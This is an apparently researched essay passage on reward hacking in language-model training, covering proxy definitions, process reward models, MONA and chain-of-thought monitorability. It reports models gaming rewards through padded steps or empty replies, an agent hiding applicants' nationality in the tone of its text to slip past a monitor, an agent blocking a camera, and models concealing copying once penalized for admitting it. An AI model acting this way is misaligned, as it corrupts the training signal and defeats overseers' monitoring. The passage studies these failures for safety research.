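In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition that does distinguish the two results. They start with a base policy, such as the model before training. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

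The reward in the example has a correlation of 0.74, so it qualifies as a proxy. The base policy's true value is 0.42, so by this definition the model that ends at 0.10 has hacked the reward and the one that ends at 0.66 has not.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments. One was a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers want short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys under normal driving. Optimizing average speed produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it didn't move. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to −57,400. In the other four environments, the proxy also correlated with the true reward at first, and optimizing it pushed the true reward below its starting level.

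Using the base policy as the threshold makes the definition easy to apply, but it can miss part of the problem when the policy improves overall. In the model that ends at 0.66, copying has grown from 10% to 15.6% of attempts, and the reward gained from that growth is worth nothing to the designers. Researchers who label individual solutions as hacked would count those copied answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition from *Correlated Proxies* and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

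Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true value after training. Let ρ be the correlation between reward and worth under the base policy, and let σᵣ and σᵥ be their standard deviations. Then

gain in true value ÷ σᵥ ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in reward ÷ σᵣ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, under the new policy, of each attempt's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1. The bound requires that the new policy never do anything that had zero probability under the base policy.

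If each complete attempt counts as a single action, the numbers from the example can go straight into the formula. Before training, σᵣ is 0.48 and σᵥ is about 0.43:

| | Gain in reward | χ² | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns individual successful paths | 0.36 | 0.56 | at least 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Only shifts between procedures, 10 rounds | 0.31 | 4.87 | at least −0.08 | 0.10 |

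The two models gain similar amounts of reward, but the model that shifts between procedures moves much further from where it started. The guarantee for that model is trivial, because the true value can't be negative anyway. Learning individual paths requires only a modest change in the probability of each attempt, so the theorem rules out reward hacking in that case.

This suggests penalizing a policy for moving too far from the base policy, as a KL penalty already does. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a χ² penalty instead, because it grows faster when the policy does something the base policy very rarely did. For agents, they also recommend comparing the situations a policy ends up in, not just its choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made similar choices to the base policy but led to dangerous glucose levels.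 Penalizing differences in the situations reached raised the true reward from the base policy's −72,600 to about −47,600, while penalizing differences in individual choices gave no improvement.

To calculate the bound, a developer has to know how strongly the reward correlates with worth. When worth depends on the path, someone has to judge a sample of paths to estimate that correlation, even if the developer never trains on those judgments.

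### Work that the reward leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in which an employer can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

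In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay per unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is how much the worker's cost of doing a little more unmeasured work rises with the amount of measured work, and *C*₂₂ is how much it rises with the amount of unmeasured work. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1. If the two tasks compete, with *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = 0.5, the best pay rate for measured work is 0.5. If doing one task makes the other easier, with a ratio of −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. At a ratio of 1, the employer should pay nothing for measured work.

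Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best under stronger conditions. The job must be worthless without the unmeasured work, and the worker must find effort on either task equally hard and be willing to do some work without any incentive. A bonus for the measured work then draws all effort away from the unmeasured work.

When the formula is applied to paths, the result depends on whether sound procedure and right answers help each other or compete. They help each other where a single wrong step usually spoils the answer, so strong training on outcomes makes sense there. If a shortcut succeeds more often than careful work, they compete. This is only an analogy, because a language model earns no wage and doesn't dislike effort. But the example has a counterpart to the fixed wage, which is no training on this reward at all. That is the best choice when the model can only shift between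 procedures, because its true value is then highest before training.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion under different assumptions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. It can always increase an attribute the proxy includes, at least slightly, by taking resources from one the proxy ignores. If the optimization converges, every ignored attribute therefore ends up at its minimum.

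One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system can raise both to about 7.1 by letting diversity and well-being fall to 0. The proxy then rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

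Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster, because it might be acceptable. But they also prove that if an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. This holds for every proxy that ignores an attribute exactly when the set of feasible states above each level of utility is closed and bounded, so that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while utility stays above that level.

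If an agent has a fixed token budget, the tokens it spends checking for side effects aren't available for finishing the task. When more work on the task always makes success at least slightly more likely, an outcome-only reward favors skipping the checks and spending the whole budget on the task.

But the theorem assumes that the proxy can always increase, and a reward of 1 or 0 can't exceed 1. Once the agent is certain to succeed, further work on the task earns nothing, so it can use the rest of its budget on checks without losing reward. The amount of checking can then drift. A length penalty would restore the competition between the task and the checks, because every token used for checking would lower the score. The theorem also requires that the two compete for a resource. When checking for side effects makes the agent more likely to succeed, the reward favors checking.

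Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can, in theory, produce value for the person. In the example, reading a sample of solutions after the first round and removing the leaked answers would have stopped the loss early.

### Is a side effect reward hacking?

Researchers disagree about whether training that changes an unrewarded trait is an example of these failures. Soubki and colleagues say that trait hitchhiking differs from reward hacking because the reward need not explicitly target the traits that spread. They add that hitchhiking can occur even when the task reward is correctly specified.

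The first reason doesn't separate the two very well, because nobody explicitly rewarded the boat in CoastRunners for driving in circles either. Their formal definition of a hitchhiker is any trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target and that selection makes more or less common. Copying in the running example fits that definition as well as the word "Sure" does.

A clearer test is whether the trait helps to earn the reward. Copying answers and following hints do help, so they are closer to reward hacking. Only the word "Sure" is a hitchhiker, meaning that it is reinforced without helping to earn the reward.

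Whether a reward is correctly specified depends on what the designers want. Soubki and colleagues recall the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. A breeder who wanted tame foxes and didn't care about their ears would see nothing wrong with this result. But if the breeder had wanted tame foxes with upright ears, tameness would have been only a proxy, and the same breeding would have damaged part of the goal.

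Shin takes the opposite position and calls the compliance gap, in which agents agree to a procedure and then don't follow it, a case of regressional Goodhart. This classification is doubtful because, when a proxy is the goal plus noise, training on the proxy should still improve compliance, only by less than the score. Under the default wording, none of the six models complied at all. If training caused this, its reward either ignored compliance or favored a competing procedure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also questions whether Goodhart's original law was about the regressional kind at all.

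Calling the gap a Goodhart effect of any kind also requires evidence that agreeing to a procedure was a better sign of following it before training, and that this relationship then collapsed. The main experiments tested finished models, so they couldn't show whether the relationship had ever been stronger. Shin cites Holmstrom and Milgrom to explain why the models followed some kinds of instruction and not others. But an incentive that all the models shared doesn't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4 always followed an instruction to compare sources one by one while three of the other five models never did.

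The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. Human goals have many dimensions and a reward has only one, so very different behaviors end up with the same score. When a reward checks only answers, careful deduction and a guess with made-up reasoning score the same if they reach the same answer. The survey argues that optimization then pushes models toward shortcuts, because they take less computation to earn a high reward.

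This account combines two claims, that very different paths can get the same score and that training favors the shortcut. The first follows from the definition of an outcome-only reward, but it doesn't imply the second. If two paths get the same score, the reward doesn't favor either, even if one uses less computation. Something else has to favor the shortcut, which might succeed more often, be easier for the model to learn, or score better because of a length penalty.

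### Failures with and without a view of the path

A reward that ignores the path can therefore coexist with a rising true value, and a reward that depends on the path can coexist with a falling one:

| | True value rises | True value falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ignores the path | The model learns individual successful paths (0.42 to 0.66) | The model only shifts between procedures (0.42 to 0.10) |
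| Reward depends on the path | The reward equals what each attempt is worth | The simulated bicycle earns points for riding in circles |

The bicycle's designers could see every move and rewarded the wrong ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small mistake of this kind can have severe effects. In its example, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. The real goal carries a large reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the designers attach even a slight reward to the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average reward stays there and never reaches the goal. The environment was built to make this point, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

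Outcome-only rewards can also fail in ways unrelated to how the model produces its output. The models that learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers, because the verifier accepted any negative number, would have failed even a user who wanted only the right number. Correcting the verifier would have fixed this without anyone checking the reasoning.

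## Rewarding the path instead, and what goes wrong there

Developers can score the procedure as well as the answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the AI organization Ought made a general case for this in 2022. They contrast outcome-based systems, which developers optimize end to end for a final result, with process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand and supervise directly.

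### The case for supervising the process

People often trust a result because of how someone reached it. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can also look for relevant studies, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest, without learning what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

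Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that this makes process supervision usable where outcomes arrive too late or never. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast of a policy's effects, but a supervisor can check today whether the forecaster used sensible evidence. They also argue that a capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find that corrupting the measure is easier than doing the work. Process supervision avoids this problem because it doesn't train on an outcome measure.

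Rewarding the process may reduce performance. Ought concedes that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that structured systems for vision and language lost out to end-to-end ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that improve a metric but make its parts harder to interpret. A commenter on Ought's post doubts this, because the people running the system would be under strong pressure to optimize for the outcome and would have no obvious reason to add such a rule.

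The supervisors also have to understand the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, but not every task will divide that way. Removing the outcome measure also only partly prevents gaming, because training will optimize for the supervisor's opinion of each step instead.

### How step-level reward models work

Nobody can read every step of millions of attempts, so developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score steps automatically. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, meaning the chance that the attempt will reach the right answer from there. People usually supply correctness labels, while value labels tend to come from sampled continuations of the solution.

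*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) criticizes automatic labeling methods for assuming that if the final answer is correct, the steps are too.

The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To use the labelers' time well, they favored solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

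To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the process reward model's estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of a representative set of MATH problems. On more than 200 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the process reward model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. An early version of GPT-4 generated the solutions, so the scores are now out of date.

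How a developer combines step scores matters much more in training, where the policy can adapt to the rule. Suppose the model in the running example writes a sound three-line derivation whose lines score 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, and then adds ten correct but needless lines that score 0.9 each:

| Rule for combining scores | Three lines | With ten needless lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.75 | 11.75 |
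| Product | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, multiplying them penalizes length even when every line is useful, and taking the minimum does neither. None of these methods necessarily catches copying. A response that consists only of the leaked answer contains no false statement, so a PRM that checks for incorrect lines has no basis for lowering its score.

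### Padding the solution

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, rewarding it for right answers and for the sum of a process reward model's scores for its steps. It was less accurate than a model rewarded only for right answers.

The model's solutions had filled up with tiny steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9, and kept writing long after it had finished. The later lines contained only a single word or an emoji. They scored just 0.1 or 0.2 each, but still added to the response's total, which reached about 146.

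Gao and colleagues propose two remedies that limit the total. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of zero and one that scores 0.4 gets −0.5, so adding good steps can't raise the total reward. The other remedy, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so most of the scores cancel over the whole solution, as they do in reward shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Both remedies made training more stable. But if steps can only lose reward, a model can exploit that too, by writing fewer of them.

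### Counting the weakest step

A mathematical argument is only as good as its worst step, so *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called PURE that values a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores.

The difference shows up in how much credit each step gets. With a sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues give an example from training in which the model wrote three steps of planning and then a solution with several mistakes. Their PRM gave the mistakes negative scores:

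| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning much more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, so the model learns to plan and never solve anything. With PURE, every step of the flawed solution becomes less likely, with the largest drop at step 5, the first mistake.

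PURE gets this effect by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

new score of step *i* = score of *i* · exp(−score of *i*/*T*) ÷ Σ over *j* of exp(−score of *j*/*T*)

Low scores get large weights. As *T* approaches zero, only the worst step counts, and every step up to and including it gets the worst step's score as credit. The table uses *T* = 1, which spreads the weight more widely, and the training runs used *T* = 0.1.

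Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When step rewards were summed, training collapsed by training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With PURE and no answer checking, the best saved version reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding right answers. Runs with step rewards took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

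PURE only delayed the gaming. In the run without answer checking, the PRM's reward kept rising around training step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads a response from left to right, so its score for such a line could not account for the missing solution. In another variant, the formula for the advantage penalized responses with many steps, so the model put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

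Checking the answers to a randomly chosen tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this model's improvement came from one of the five benchmarks, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The other two models also did best with the mixture, by 2 to 3 points.

Rewards based on checked answers also have loopholes. In a run that gave the PRM's scores twice the usual weight, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted these responses, the PRM's training data contained no such repetition, and the run collapsed within five updates.

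Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw similar repetition with two other PRMs, whose rewards rose while accuracy fell. They instead estimate, for each step, the probability *h* that the reasoning goes wrong there, given that it was fine until then. The reward for the step is log(1 − *h*), which is never positive, so adding steps can't raise the total reward. The rewards sum to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution succeeds. This is the product rule of Lightman and colleagues in logarithmic form.

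Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee that optimal policies stay the same. That guarantee can't explain why the method works without answer checking, since there is then no original reward to preserve. Because the potential isn't set to zero at the end, one grade for the complete path remains, and the model learns from it. Without checked answers, the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.0% for training on right answers. Adding checked answers lowered the AIME score to 33.3% but raised the scores on the other five benchmarks, so single results on small tests deserve some caution.

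Pan and colleagues consider this kind of gaming structural, because a reward model is given only the text and can't verify the reasoning that produced it. Better judges should still leave less to exploit. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues used had an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.2 for a judge with only 4 billion parameters, which was trained on outcome labels alone and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper's explanation is that in mathematics the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, so the same training might work less well where a shortcut breaks that link.

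Juneja and colleagues instead train a judge against a second model that corrupts correct steps and earns a reward when the judge fails to detect the error, so the mistakes get subtler as the judge improves. Solvers guided by this judge were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than solvers guided by the best competing PRM. In the experiment, the judge guided models that had already been trained, which is an easier test than scoring a policy that is being trained against it.

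### Paying for process only when the answer is right

Many methods combine both kinds of reward so that good-looking steps can't make up for a wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues describe several. Posterior-GRPO, a programming method, adds the process reward only if the program works. PAPO uses process scores only to compare correct responses with one another. PROF filters the training data, keeping right answers with high process scores and wrong answers with low ones.

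With such a condition, "Happy Birthday" earns nothing. The process score can only separate attempts that an answer check would score equally, and these are the attempts an outcome-only reward doesn't choose between. The disadvantage is that a sound derivation with a mistake in the last line also earns nothing.

The condition doesn't guarantee that the best procedure wins, either. Suppose a perfect judge in the running example gives derived answers a quality of 1, guessed answers 0.5 and copied answers 0. The reward is 1 + *w* · quality for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average rewards are then

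derive: 0.5 · (1 + *w*)

guess and check: 0.8 · (1 + 0.5*w*)

copy: 1

At *w* = 1, guessing earns 1.2 on average, while deriving and copying both earn 1. Deriving earns the most only when *w* is greater than 3, because the judge's preference has to outweigh algebra's 50% failure rate. A real judge will make some mistakes, and a weight that large increases their effect on the reward.

### MONA: one step at a time

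Some gaming takes several steps, where an early action serves only to make a later reward easier to get. In *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent multi-step gaming even when nobody can recognize it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

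reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, because useful preparation earns approval, but it learns only plans that look good to the overseer in advance. If an obscure maneuver in step 1 produces a huge reward in step 5, that reward does not reinforce the maneuver.

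Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that did little more than pass them. This agent got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

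To see why, suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and the program then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.6 and 2, so it favors trivial tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests, which are equal. This removes the reason to write trivial tests but gives no reason to write thorough ones, so the agent's starting habits determine which it writes. An overseer who valued coverage would score thorough tests higher, giving the agent a reason to write them.

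In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality.

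The ordinarily trained agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, favorably, and called the same figures worrying when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

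The monitor can't be blamed for the agent hiding the information, because the agent also hid it in an experiment where the researchers got the sign of the penalty wrong and rewarded it for mentioning nationality. This was probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for right decisions was enough to make it use what it wasn't supposed to know.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't. The researchers also added noise to the overseer's forecasts. The agent then had to look a few steps further ahead to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, it could do so without blocking the camera over a range of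 look-ahead lengths.

Forecasts used to reward a step must not depend on what actually happens afterward. Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of approval that did. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, then based approval on the score of the result. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Step labels made by sampling continuations have the same weakness, since they reward a step for its results whether or not anyone understands how it produced them.

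MONA doesn't prevent gaming that fits into a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could still write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs. MONA also leaves the agent an incentive to impress the overseer, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning that move. For this reason, the researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

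### Grading whole proofs

Developers can also ask for an output that contains the argument, which avoids scoring steps separately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them valid. They therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

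The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had graded. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and theirs, provided its output followed the required format. This was itself an outcome-only reward, so the verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while reporting flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

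They then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work, with the reward

0.76 · grade of the proof + 0.24 · quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment is its agreement with the verifier's grade multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits this with accurate reasons, and 0 if it claims that the proof is perfect. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

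As the proofs improved, their mistakes got harder to find. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the problems it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with those of experts.

With a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier. The comparisons with other models on easier problems are weaker evidence because the team's own verifier graded them.

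The reward leaves open how the model found the argument, as it does with machine-checked proofs in Lean. This verifier is a learned model, so a policy might exploit its errors, but unlike Lean it can grade arguments that nobody has translated into a formal language.

### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded

Other researchers argue that developers should not apply rewards to a model's written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model has to think in words, people have a chance to notice if it intends to misbehave. They call this chance fragile, because a model trained to produce reasoning that looks good may stop writing down what drives its answer.

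In the running example, a model that writes "the answer is in the prompt" is easy to catch. Suppose the developers subtract 0.5 whenever the model writes that it is copying. Copying openly now earns 0.5, the same as algebra earns on average, but copying silently still earns 1. The penalty makes silent copying the highest-scoring option and removes the evidence that made copying easy to catch. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that penalizing a model's bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and continue the behavior.

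This conflicts with the case for process supervision less than it seems to. Ought wants people to supervise a system's steps so that they know what it is doing, and Korbak and colleagues want to protect the chain of thought as a source of that knowledge. A developer can grade a proof, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, or approve an agent's actions, as MONA does, without scoring the private reasoning that comes first. The conflict is sharper for PRMs that score the chain of thought itself, and for rewards that favor causally important reasoning, which try to make reasoning more informative by training on it.

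Reasoning can still be misleading when it is left out of the reward. An answer-based reward gives no credit for disclosing a shortcut, and training on outputs can also change the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Leaving the reasoning out only avoids directly rewarding the model for making its account look better.

Developers' published methods follow this advice only in part. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for R1 did not score the reasoning, but its safety reward did. In 2026, *Rufus-Air* and *Intern-S2-Preview* still used rewards that depended partly on the path, such as the length penalty in *Rufus-Air*. A length penalty isn't aimed at admissions of copying, so it creates less pressure to hide them than the 0.5 penalty in the example. But an admission takes up tokens, and a model that has to be brief may drop it along with everything else the answer doesn't need.
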